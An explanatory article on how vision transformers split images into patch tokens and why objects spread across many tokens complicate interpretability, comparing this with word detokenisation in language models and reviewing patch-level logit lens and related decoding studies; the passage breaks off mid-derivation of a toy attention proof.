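# Studying objects that span several image tokens in vision models

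## How a vision transformer turns an image into tokens

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. It represents each patch as a vector, or list of numbers, called an image token or patch token, which every layer of the network updates. Vision transformers classify photographs, outline objects, estimate depth, and process images for chat assistants.

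The patch grid doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A dog in the foreground may cover two hundred patches, and a patch at the tip of its ear will also contain some of the sofa behind it. To learn what the model represents about the dog, researchers have to find out which tokens carry that information and whether any single token carries enough of it. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has several methods for this, all of which start from the tokens.

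### From pixels to vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave the vision transformer the form that most later models keep. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels on a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, an image of 518 by 518 pixels cut into 14-pixel patches gives a grid of 37 rows and 37 columns, or 1,369 patches. This image size comes from *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced an image encoder that Meta trained without labels. The encoder's training ended with a short phase at this resolution.

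Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 588 numbers. A step called linear projection uses a learned matrix, the same for every patch, to turn these numbers into a vector of the model's working width, which is 1,536 numbers in the largest DINOv2 model. At this stage a token depends only on its own pixels, so two identical patches of blue sky have identical vectors wherever they are in the image.

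To tell the patches apart, the model adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector for its place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave these vectors no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start, so a model with 37 patches per row has to learn from data that the 38th patch lies directly below the first. After training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column.

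The sequence also gets one extra vector with no patch behind it, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image and often provides the model's output. The photograph now has 1,370 tokens. (Some models add a few register tokens too, which take over a storage role that certain patch tokens otherwise assume.)

The tokens then pass through a series of layers, 40 of them in the largest DINOv2 model. Each layer has an attention step and a step that processes each token separately. In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares each token's query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and gives that token the weighted sum of all the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned matrices. For 1,370 tokens, one head in one layer computes almost 1.9 million weights.

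Attention in a vision transformer runs in both directions, so a patch at the top left and one at the bottom right can draw on each other within the same layer. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that without an order among the tokens, it can be unclear which way information flows.

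Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its result to what was there:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Here z stands for the tokens entering the layer, Norm rescales each vector, and MLP is a small network applied to one token at a time. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each token keeps the same position in this stream throughout the model, so one can follow the vector of patch 500 from the first layer to the last.

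A token keeps its position in the grid, but its content changes as attention brings in information from other tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. Some heads already covered most of the image in the lowest layers, others stayed local, and the average distance grew with depth. A late-layer token at the dog's ear may therefore hold information about the tail or the sofa, so its position is only a loose guide to what it represents.

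### Which tokens the training loss acts on

The information in a patch token depends heavily on the training objective, because only some objectives set a target for patch tokens.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their main models on labelled images. They attached a classifier to the final class token and compared its output with the label. Patch tokens affect this loss only through the information that attention passes from them to the class token, so changes to them after the last attention step have no effect on it.

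CLIP has the same structure, with captions in place of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million images with accompanying text. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between each image's vector and its own text's vector, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations. Each image is represented by one vector, taken from the class token. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes CLIP's weakness at matching regions with words to the absence of the final-layer patch tokens from the loss.

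The network may still contain the information, though. *TraceCLIP* (2026) compares patch features with the text vector of a category. The final patch tokens were poor at distinguishing and locating regions, while each patch's contributions to the class token in the late layers did much better. Anyone who looks only at CLIP's last layer can easily underestimate what the model computes about a region.

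DINOv2 uses neither labels nor captions. Its training runs two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's. One loss concerns the class token: student and teacher receive different crops of an image, and the student's output has to match the teacher's. A second loss, from an earlier method called iBOT, concerns the patches. Training hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and at each hidden position the student's token has to match the teacher's token for the same place. Both losses have the form

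L = −Σ p_t log p_s

where p_t and p_s are the score distributions that teacher and student compute from the token in question. To fill a hidden position the student must use the patches around it, which, as *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) argues, leads each token to carry information about the meaning of its neighbours.

In *DINOv2*'s ablations, dropping the patch loss lowered ImageNet classification accuracy only slightly, from 85.8% to 85.3%. On ADE20K, a set of scenes with hand-drawn regions, segmentation quality fell by almost three points, from 47.1 to 44.2. This suggests that the patch loss helps patch tokens encode what is where in an image, at least as measured against the regions annotators drew.

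The patch loss helps less with fine local detail. The student learns to match the teacher's vector rather than the pixels, so it can succeed with tokens that agree on "building" but lose detail about the windows. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes with and without the patch loss. In the two smaller sizes, the loss made patches harder to match between views of the same image. A tracker built on one of these models was more prone to swap two similar dogs when they overlapped in a video. In the two larger sizes, matching stayed as good or improved, but colour and texture became harder to recover from the last layer. The models were trained only on ImageNet, a far smaller collection than DINOv2's, so the results suggest that the released models may have similar problems but don't establish that they do.

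DINOv3 keeps both losses and scales the network to 6.7 billion parameters, with patches of 16 pixels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that classification kept improving through long training while segmentation declined after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period patch tokens grew more similar to the class token, in other words less local. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, takes an earlier checkpoint with better patch tokens and penalises the difference between two tables of similarities:

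L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the student's patch tokens for one image, scaled to unit length, and X_G holds those of the earlier checkpoint, so multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. The vectors can change as long as these similarities stay the same. DINOv3's training therefore directly constrained the similarities used to group its patches, while CLIP's training did not.

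The masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to predict missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) remove 75% of the patches at random and run the encoder on the rest, which is 49 out of 196 for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. A small decoder then reconstructs the missing pixels, and the loss counts only the error on the removed patches. They remove so many patches because images are redundant, and a model can fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it without representing much of what the picture shows. MAE's patch tokens have to keep enough appearance for reconstruction, so Weng and colleagues used MAE as a reference point for recoverable pixel detail. It scored strongly on average colour even in deep layers.

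### How image tokens reach a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) combines an image encoder with a language model. In the usual structure, as *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, the encoder produces image tokens, a projector maps each one to the width of the language model's vectors, and the language model processes the results together with the text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open design, the projector is a small network. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) follows LLaVA-1.5's recipe, which trains the projector first and then the projector and language model together. Neither stage changes the encoder, so the language model can't use anything that the encoder's pre-training left out of the patch tokens.

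At 336 pixels and 14-pixel patches, that design passes on 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Many newer systems merge neighbouring patches first to save computation. The encoder in *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) merges blocks of s × s patches, which divides the count by s². *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) merges 2 × 2 blocks and passes a 448-pixel image to the language model as 196 tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-pixel image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token covers 16 patches, a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and anything smaller shares its token with its surroundings.

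### Objects, parts and concepts

Suppose the 518-pixel photograph shows a mug 140 pixels wide and 168 tall on a table. If the mug lines up with the grid, it occupies 10 × 12 = 120 patches. Its handle, 42 by 70 pixels, takes up 15 of those, and several of them also show the table through the loop.

An object is a single thing in the scene, which in an experiment means whatever the dataset's annotators outlined as one instance. If they outlined a mug as a whole, the handle is a part, and a method that separates it from the body has made an error. The same output from the same model would be correct on a dataset that outlines handles separately.

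Real datasets differ in this way. Joseph mentions an ImageNet photograph labeled only "burrito", although it also shows the man eating it, his shirt and the cutlery. The ADE20K outlines that Weng and colleagues examined can treat a building as one region with no separate windows, so a model's score doesn't improve if its tokens distinguish the windows.

A concept is any property, part, object or category that a model represents and a person can recognise. "White", "handle", "mug" and "crockery" are all concepts, and one patch can be an instance of all four. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for yellow, wing, goldfinch, bird or animal.

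A multi-token concept is one whose representation is spread over several tokens, so that no single token is enough to identify it. An object can cover many patches without its concept being multi-token. The mug covers 120 patches, but by the last layer attention may have copied "mug" into every one of their tokens, and any one of them would then be enough to identify it. The concept is multi-token if one token encodes the curve of the rim, another encodes the handle, and only the two together distinguish a mug from a bowl. A concept may be multi-token at one layer of a model and not at another. This definition leaves open the question of object binding, which is how the model represents which patches belong together. With two identical mugs side by side, every mug token might encode "mug" without any of them encoding which mug it belongs to.

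### The basic instruments

Five tools recur in this research, most of them adapted from work on language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how they carry over to multimodal models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. If it can predict "mug" from a token's activations, they contain that information, though the model may not use it.

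A lens translates one token's vector into labels, words or phrases. For example, Joseph fed each final-layer patch token of an ImageNet classifier into the output layer meant for the class token. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, that layer labeled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's as toilet, even though the training loss was never computed on those tokens' outputs.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature and has a strength on each token. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2.

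The remaining two tools change the model's activations. Ablation removes or replaces some of them to measure how the output changes. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. Joseph changed a prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching a single attention head at the class token. An object such as a mug has no single token of its own, so the same experiment on it requires first choosing which patch tokens to copy.

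## Why an image token is not an object, and why text is easier

Choosing those tokens is hard because patches and objects are mismatched in four ways. An object usually covers many tokens, and one token often covers parts of several objects. A patch can fit labels at several levels, from a colour to a species. Within a few layers, attention also mixes information from elsewhere in the image into each token. Language models have a milder form of the problem, since many words and names take up more than one token. Many of the methods used on images come from research on language models, so it matters how similar the two problems are.

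### Patches against outlines

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *ObjecTok* that VLMs miscount objects, or describe ones that aren't there, because objects are split across patches and mixed within them. When they gave a VLM one extra token per object, it did better on tests for these errors. But the extra tokens came from a segmentation model and a second image encoder, so these added networks may account for part of the gain.

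In a model with 14-pixel patches, a rectangular object 140 pixels wide and 210 pixels tall fills exactly 10 × 15 = 150 tokens if its edges line up with the grid. If the same object is shifted 7 pixels to the right and 7 pixels down, it touches 11 × 16 = 176 tokens, and only the inner 9 × 14 = 126 contain no background. The other 50 form a border one patch thick, in which the four corner patches are three-quarters background and the remaining 46 are half background.

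The object can sit in 14 × 14 = 196 positions relative to the grid, and only one lines it up in both directions. In 169 of them, or 86%, it lines up in neither direction and touches 176 tokens. Real objects also have curved outlines, which cut through patches wherever the object lies.

A rectangle m patches wide and n patches tall that is misaligned with the patch grid in both directions touches (m + 1)(n + 1) tokens, of which 2(m + n) are mixed, meaning they also contain background. The number of mixed tokens grows with the object's perimeter, while the number containing only the object grows with its area, so small objects have a larger share of mixed tokens. For an object of 28 by 42 pixels, 10 of the 12 tokens are mixed. Merging patches raises this share for large objects too. If a VLM merges 2 × 2 blocks of patches, and the 140 by 210 object starts 7 pixels in from the corner of a block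 in both directions, the object touches 48 merged tokens, and half of them contain background.

Researchers have to decide whether to include the border tokens. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) represents a part such as a beak by averaging all the vision transformer's patch tokens that overlap it. For the shifted object, that would mean averaging over an area that is 15% background. Leaving out the border tokens would avoid this, but it would also discard the object's outline and leave almost no tokens for a small object.

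### Labels at several levels, and content from elsewhere

Even when a patch contains only the object, it can be unclear what its token represents. All five labels for Joseph's goldfinch patch, from "yellow" to "animal", are correct, so finding one of them in the token doesn't rule out the others. A probe that predicts "bird" from this token may be detecting a representation of birds, or only a colour that was common among the birds in its training images. Joseph adds that some of the ambiguity comes from culture and imprecise language, and a finer grid wouldn't remove that.

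Other patches suggest no useful label. Kalibhat, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of using Semantically Meaningful Tokens for Visual Representation Learning*, cut up a photograph of a dog by the sea and found that some squares could be mistaken for blue marble or brushed metal when seen alone. *ImagePiece* (2024) gives a similar example of a plain blue patch that a viewer can identify as part of a bus only when the neighbouring patches are visible.

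These examples concern what a person can tell from one patch's pixels. Inside the model, attention could add "bus" to the blue patch's token, which would partly make up for splitting the bus across tokens.

The model could also add "bus" to the token for a piece of road beside the bus. In that case, finding "bus" in a token wouldn't show that the bus is at that position. According to earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Compression* (2026), the residual stream helps preserve local detail, but in large models some patch tokens with unusually large vectors collect global information and represent their own patch less reliably.

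Elisha and colleagues go further and say that vision transformers have no inherent spatial correspondence. They map where a concept appears, but only for convolutional networks (an older design that processes images through small local filters), and leave transformers to future work. The claim of no correspondence seems too strong, because Joseph's lens labelled the cat and toilet patches correctly.

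### How language models assemble words

Kalibhat and colleagues contrast patches with words, which have a meaning of their own. But language models don't always receive whole words, because their tokenisers keep frequent words intact and split rarer ones into pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's Llama 2 tokeniser splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these means north or east. Names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg" also have meanings that their individual tokens lack.

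*Subobject-level Image Tokenization* (Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison, between patches and character n-grams, which are runs of a fixed number of characters. Cutting a sentence every four characters would split words at arbitrary points and join the end of one word to the start of the next. Ordinary text tokens also split words but rarely join parts of different words, so text has no common equivalent of an image token that covers several objects. This difference comes from the square grid, and a tokeniser that follows object outlines could reduce it.

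Language models combine the pieces of a word in their early layers. Researchers call this detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last token of a split word comes to represent the whole word. They inserted that token's vector from Llama 2 7B into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

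In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last token only registers a familiar sequence of pieces. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, then trained a simple classifier to tell real words from nonwords. It was 89% accurate on the last token's vector, but only 61% accurate on the second-to-last token of longer words, which also follows a familiar sequence. This suggests that the last token represents the completed word.

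Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of the same process. They trained probes to predict a token and its nearby tokens from that token's vector. The accuracy of these probes fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, but not at other tokens. It was as if a representation of "Star Wars" had replaced the separate pieces "Star" and "Wars".

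They then used the drop to search for the units a model treats as words. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the search recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, 44.9% of which were split words or names. But although the erasure effect was clear on average, the search found fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the assembly to particular steps. They split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Llama 2 reconstructed "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. Busigin and Pinter then copied the output of one early attention step, at the shared token "or", from a successful run into a failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run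 and a full reconstruction of the successful run's word.

In pairs that shared their first token instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with information about the current one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models, mostly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

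Researchers disagree about how the MLP does this. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves a stored representation of the word. When they removed the roughly 5% of MLP updates that matched the full word, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Busigin and Pinter reject retrieval from a discrete store because scaling the MLP's output up or down changed the result smoothly, with no threshold. But gradually scaling up a retrieved vector could also have a gradual effect, so this evidence doesn't seem decisive. Kaplan and colleagues also allow for a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors for one word.

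For the comparison with images, where the model combines a word's tokens matters more than how. Tokens in these language models can draw only on earlier ones, so a word's last token is the first that can draw on all of its pieces, and researchers know to look there. As Feucht and colleagues put it, a model can't connect "Space" with Seattle until "Needle" has appeared, because the next word might have been "Station". Busigin and Pinter could also check their results against the vector that the model computes when the word arrives as a single token. They left out words that the tokeniser always splits, because those have no such vector. An object in an image has no last token, and no single-token version to check against.

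### Which differences are of kind and which of degree

Joseph lists five differences between vision and language transformers. Vision transformers usually have attention in both directions, a class token in place of next-word prediction, no standard dictionary, and patch size as an extra setting. They also vary widely in design and training loss. Other researchers point to features of images themselves. A difference is one of kind if text has no counterpart, so a method for text needs a new step for images, and one of degree if text has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

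Unlike a language model, a vision model has no fixed vocabulary of input tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 possible tokens, and the token for "table" starts with the same vector in every sentence. *Wavelet-Based Image Tokenizer for Vision Transformers* (2024) notes that a single pixel can take 2²⁴ values, or almost 17 million. A 14×14-pixel patch has 196 pixels, which allows 2⁴⁷⁰⁴ different patches. A researcher can collect thousands of sentences that contain the same token, but two photographs will hardly ever share an identical patch that contains part of an object.

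The contrast is weaker deeper in the network. The experiments on split words suggest that language models also represent units that aren't in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues had no authoritative list of these units, so when they recovered odd sequences from Llama 3, such as "by per capita income", they couldn't tell whether these were errors in their method or real units of the model.

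Vision's lack of an agreed list of concepts is better seen as a difference of degree from text. Text at least offers words as a starting point, and a writer who chooses "goldfinch" over "bird" has chosen a level of description. A photograph of the bird doesn't specify one. Joseph uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a makeshift dictionary for vision, with some odd results. For example, the lens labelled the middle of a green apple "bagel". *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reports that when researchers translated a VLM's image tokens into words, the results looked more like mixtures of concepts than single words.

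Text differs in kind from images because it has a reading order, though part of the difference comes from the choice of model. Joseph mentions Image GPT, a vision transformer that generates an image piece by piece, so that each piece can draw only on earlier ones. In such a model, an object's last token would be whichever part of the object came last in the scan, perhaps a table leg. Chen and colleagues argue that the parts of an image don't form a one-dimensional causal sequence as words do, so they trained their language model to predict only the text tokens.

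The lack of order also makes some findings about language models harder to apply to vision models. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Joseph notes that this definition doesn't work when attention runs in both directions, because "earlier" and "next" no longer have a clear meaning.

Image tokens do get an order when they enter the language model of a VLM, and researchers have looked for an equivalent of the last token there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes conflicting results. Basu and colleagues found that the VLM LLaVA summarises visual information in the final image tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from image tokens to the last row and saw little effect. Even if such a summary exists, it would cover the whole image, not one object in it.

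Chen and colleagues say the one fundamental difference between images and languages is the number of dimensions. This may be a modest problem for the model, because position embeddings can encode the layout of the grid. In their own system, they only had to add each segment's coordinates and size to its token to include the layout.

The second dimension matters much more to a researcher who has to find the object. In a grid with 37 columns, the aligned object of 10 by 15 patches becomes 15 separate runs of 10 tokens, with 27 other tokens between consecutive runs. A split word is normally one unbroken run, so Feucht and colleagues could score every possible run in a document and keep the best ones. A line of 9 tokens has 45 unbroken runs, while a 3 × 3 grid of patches has 218 connected regions, counting patches as connected if they share an edge. The gap widens quickly as the grid grows. A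 real image has too many regions to score them all, so a method for images needs another way to propose which tokens belong together.

Occlusion can split a connected region. If a pole two patches wide stands in front of the middle of the aligned object, it leaves two blocks of 60 tokens each, with none of the object visible between them. Text also has split units, as in "switch the old lamp off", where "the old lamp" separates the two parts of the verb, so images and text differ here only in degree. But the score that Feucht and colleagues used covers only unbroken sequences, so their results don't show how language models handle split units.

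Occlusion also leaves part of an object without a token. *Beyond Compression* cites evidence that vision transformers are robust to heavy disturbance of an image's spatial structure. However, a model can recognise a bus from one visible half without representing the two halves as parts of the same bus.

The number of tokens varies for both words and objects, but far more for objects. Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. In the sample of split words that Kaplan and colleagues used, 53% had two tokens, 37.3% had three and the rest had four. By comparison, doubling the resolution of the photograph takes the aligned object from 150 tokens to 600, and moving the camera back can reduce it to a handful. Patch size also changes the count. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) covers a range from 196 tokens for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches to 50,176 with one-pixel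 patches. A method that adds up evidence over an object's tokens will give more weight to the same mug when it is closer to the camera, unless the researcher corrects for size.

### How far methods for text carry over

One reply is that these differences matter less than they seem to, because vision and language networks are so similar. Joseph answers "yes and no" to the question of whether interpretability for images is really that different, and notes that many techniques for language models carry over. Lin and colleagues conclude from their survey that these techniques extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers treat image and text inputs in similar ways.

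The reply is convincing for the techniques themselves. Probes and sparse autoencoders take vectors as input, and they work the same way whether a vector came from a word or a patch. A lens needs a set of labels to translate into, which an image classifier or the language model in a VLM can supply. Activation patching works on any position in the network.

It is less convincing for objects, because all these techniques require the researcher to choose a position first. Joseph switched the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching the class token. This is the closest thing in a vision transformer to the last token of a text, since it has a known position and feeds directly into the prediction. But it gathers information from the whole image, so there is no obvious place in it to change one of two cats without changing the other.

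Findings from language models don't always hold in multimodal models, even when the same method works on both. Lin and colleagues write that the upper layers of language models mainly represent abstract meaning. In multimodal models, probing suggests that the middle layers better capture how image and text relate, while the upper layers often emphasise local details or biases from the text. They also list two problems that moderate adjustments haven't solved: describing visual vectors in terms that people can understand, and tracing the full set of components that a multimodal model uses for a given task.

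## Reading tokens one at a time

The way to find an object's tokens that takes the least compute is to decode every token in the image. This means translating each token separately into a label, placing the labels over the image at the tokens' positions, and looking for the object on the resulting map. It takes a single run of the model and usually no training. The maps often resemble a segmentation of the image, which has made them popular. But in some widely used models, background tokens score higher for the object's name than the object's own tokens do.

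### The logit lens on patches

An image classifier ends with a matrix E that has one row per class. The model normalises the final class token and multiplies it by E, which gives one score, or logit, per class. The patch-level logit lens does the same with a patch token x from any layer:

p = E · Norm(x)

The highest entry of p gives a label for the patch. Computing the entry for one class, such as "cat", at every patch gives a heat map of that class. A writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020.

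Joseph's map of the cat in the toilet came from a classifier's last layer. Joseph also decoded the earlier layers, where the first animal label, "dog", appeared just before the ninth block and "cat" appeared one block later.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, measured how often the labels are right. They used seven vision transformers and, for most of them, ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Each token gets a score

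r = 1 − k/|C|

where |C| is the number of classes and k is the rank of the image's correct class in p, counting from zero. A score of 1 means that the correct class came first. In the last layer, 60.73% of patch tokens reached this score in a model with 32-pixel patches, 67.04% in one with 16-pixel patches, and 72.58% in a deeper model. With 1,000 classes, guessing would give 0.1%.

Vilas and colleagues found that, in every model they tested on these photographs, the share of images with at least one correctly labelled patch was higher than the model's accuracy. They conclude that some tokens of misclassified images still hold information about the correct class. That seems right, but the comparison favors the patches, since an image has dozens of them and only one has to be correct.

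A patch of fur seems to get the label "cat" partly from other patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in the model with 32-pixel patches, the share of correct labels fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token had no effect. Removing so much attention puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the drop may come from general disruption to the network.

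In the same model, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of the patches on the object, but also for 56.24% of background patches. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, 38.68% of the remaining background patches still produced its class. Much of the labelling in the background must therefore come from the setting, as when grassland suggests a zebra. When they removed the background instead, the figure for the object's patches fell to 44.70%.

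### Matching image tokens to words in context

In a VLM, the lens can use the language model's vocabulary instead of a list of classes. Several groups, including Neo and colleagues in their study of LLaVA, have multiplied image tokens by the matrix that the language model uses to choose its next word. Researchers can also compare image tokens with the language model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any processing. Each method uses one fixed set of reference vectors at every layer, and each vector stands for a single vocabulary token, which may be only a fragment of a word.

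In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare image tokens with words in context instead. They run the language model on 2.99 million short captions and store the caption tokens' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry. To decode an image token, they compute its cosine similarity with the stored vectors from all eight layers and return the closest matches with their captions. A patch of a church tower might match the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. The stored vectors take up about 26 gigabytes per language model, and a search takes around 29 milliseconds per image.

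They tested the method on 15 VLMs. Nine were their own combinations of three language models with three image encoders, in which they trained only the projector between the two. The other six were released systems such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. For each sampled patch, they gave GPT-5 the top five words and the image with the patch and its eight neighbours outlined. GPT-5 counted the token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. It agreed well with human annotators on 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

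Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of the image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the input embeddings and 24% for the logit lens. The logit lens did worst in early layers, where it stayed below 25% in the nine purpose-built models. It also tends to return what might come next rather than what is there. For example, it gave "potato" for a patch of printed text that LatentLens decoded as "couch". Among the released systems, LatentLens made 86% of tokens interpretable in the smaller Molmo model but only 33% to 35% in two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

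The 68% figure measures whether a token can be put into words, which is easier than showing where an object is. A word also counted if it named something elsewhere in the image or was only conceptually related to the patch. In three of the models, searching 0.1% of the stored vectors made 58.4% of tokens interpretable, compared with 71.6% for the full set, so a rough match was often enough. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether these readings bear on what the VLM writes.

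Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter criterion in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and found much lower numbers. Their method, EmbedLens, uses the input embeddings as its reference. They took photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects, and checked whether each token inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among its top five words. About 2% of these tokens did when they entered the language model, and about 10% did after the seventh layer.

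Krojer and colleagues got 32% from essentially the same lens. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of success. A token on a person's arm that decodes to "sleeve" would pass the GPT-5 test but fail the COCO one. Bounding boxes also include some background, which lowers the COCO figure further.

The two groups agree on why the older lenses do badly in early layers. Image tokens may enter the language model in a form that suits its middle layers, in which case neither the input embeddings nor the output matrix is the right reference for them. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the model are most similar to words as represented in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that image tokens skipped the first few layers, and its average score on their benchmarks rose slightly, from 52.7 to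 53.3 in the best case.

### Maps that favour the background

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether these maps point to the object at all. They assign a token to the object, M, if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's outline, and to the background otherwise. Each token j gets a score S_j for the object's true class. In a classifier this is the logit. In a model such as CLIP it is the cosine similarity between the token, after the model's own final projection, and the text "a photo of a …" with the class filled in. They then average the scores over the object and over the background:

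S_obj = (1/|M|) Σ_{j in M} S_j

S_bg = (1/|Mᶜ|) Σ_{j not in M} S_j

where Mᶜ is the set of background tokens. The model's overall measure, A, is the share of images in which S_obj is greater than S_bg. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between.

Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Every contrastive model (one trained, like CLIP, to match images with texts) was inverted. The table shows some results. In the model names, the letters before the slash indicate the model's size, and the number after it is the patch width in pixels.

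| Model | Training | A | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 98.4% | aligned |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | labels, different optimiser | 6.4% | inverted |
| DeiT-B/16 | labels | 92.2% | aligned |
| DeiT-S/16 | labels | 1.4% | inverted |
| DINOv2-g/14 | no labels, classifier added later | 75.6% | aligned |
| DINOv2-g/14 with registers | no labels, classifier added later | 96.8% | aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | no labels, classifier added later | 63.5% | unexplainable |
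| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | no labels, classifier added later | 41.1% | unexplainable |
| SigLIP-B/32 | image–text pairs | 22.5% | inverted |
| CLIP-L/14 | image–text pairs | 4.3% | inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | image–text pairs | 2.0% | inverted |

A model with inverted maps can still be good at its task. DeiT-S/16, for example, classified 90.6% of the same images correctly. The architecture doesn't determine the regime, since the two ViT-B/16 models have the same design but were trained differently. The regime can also vary within one model. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were aligned for objects other than animals but unexplainable for animals.

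Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The classifiers stayed inverted when cosine similarity replaced logits, so the length of the vectors wasn't responsible. The researchers also suspected CLIP's batch-wide loss, but a model they trained with SigLIP's loss, which treats each image–caption pair separately, was inverted too. Among the OpenCLIP models, an open family trained like CLIP, more data and longer training tended to make the inversion stronger.

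Decoding one layer before the last is sensible, but it doesn't fix an inverted map. The training loss of CLIP and most classifiers doesn't act on the last layer's patch tokens, so any pattern on a last-layer map is a by-product of weights that training adjusted for the class token. Schaffer and colleagues therefore used the layer before it, whose patch tokens the class token still draws on. When they also checked the last layer, every model stayed in the same regime. CLIP-B/16, for example, went from 2.0% to 14.3%.

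They also proved that a model can classify optimally with any of the three kinds of map. The proof concerns a toy transformer with a single attention step, and the idea behind it is fairly simple. Suppose that patch n starts with an amount of evidence e_n for some class, and that E_tot is the sum over all patches. Attention adds α · E_tot to every token, where α is a constant set by the weights, and the classifier divides by α. The class token starts with no evidence of its own, so it ends up with

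α · E_tot / α = E_tot

whatever α is. A patch token also keeps its own evidence, and ends up with

(e_n + α · E_tot) / α = E_tot + e_n/α

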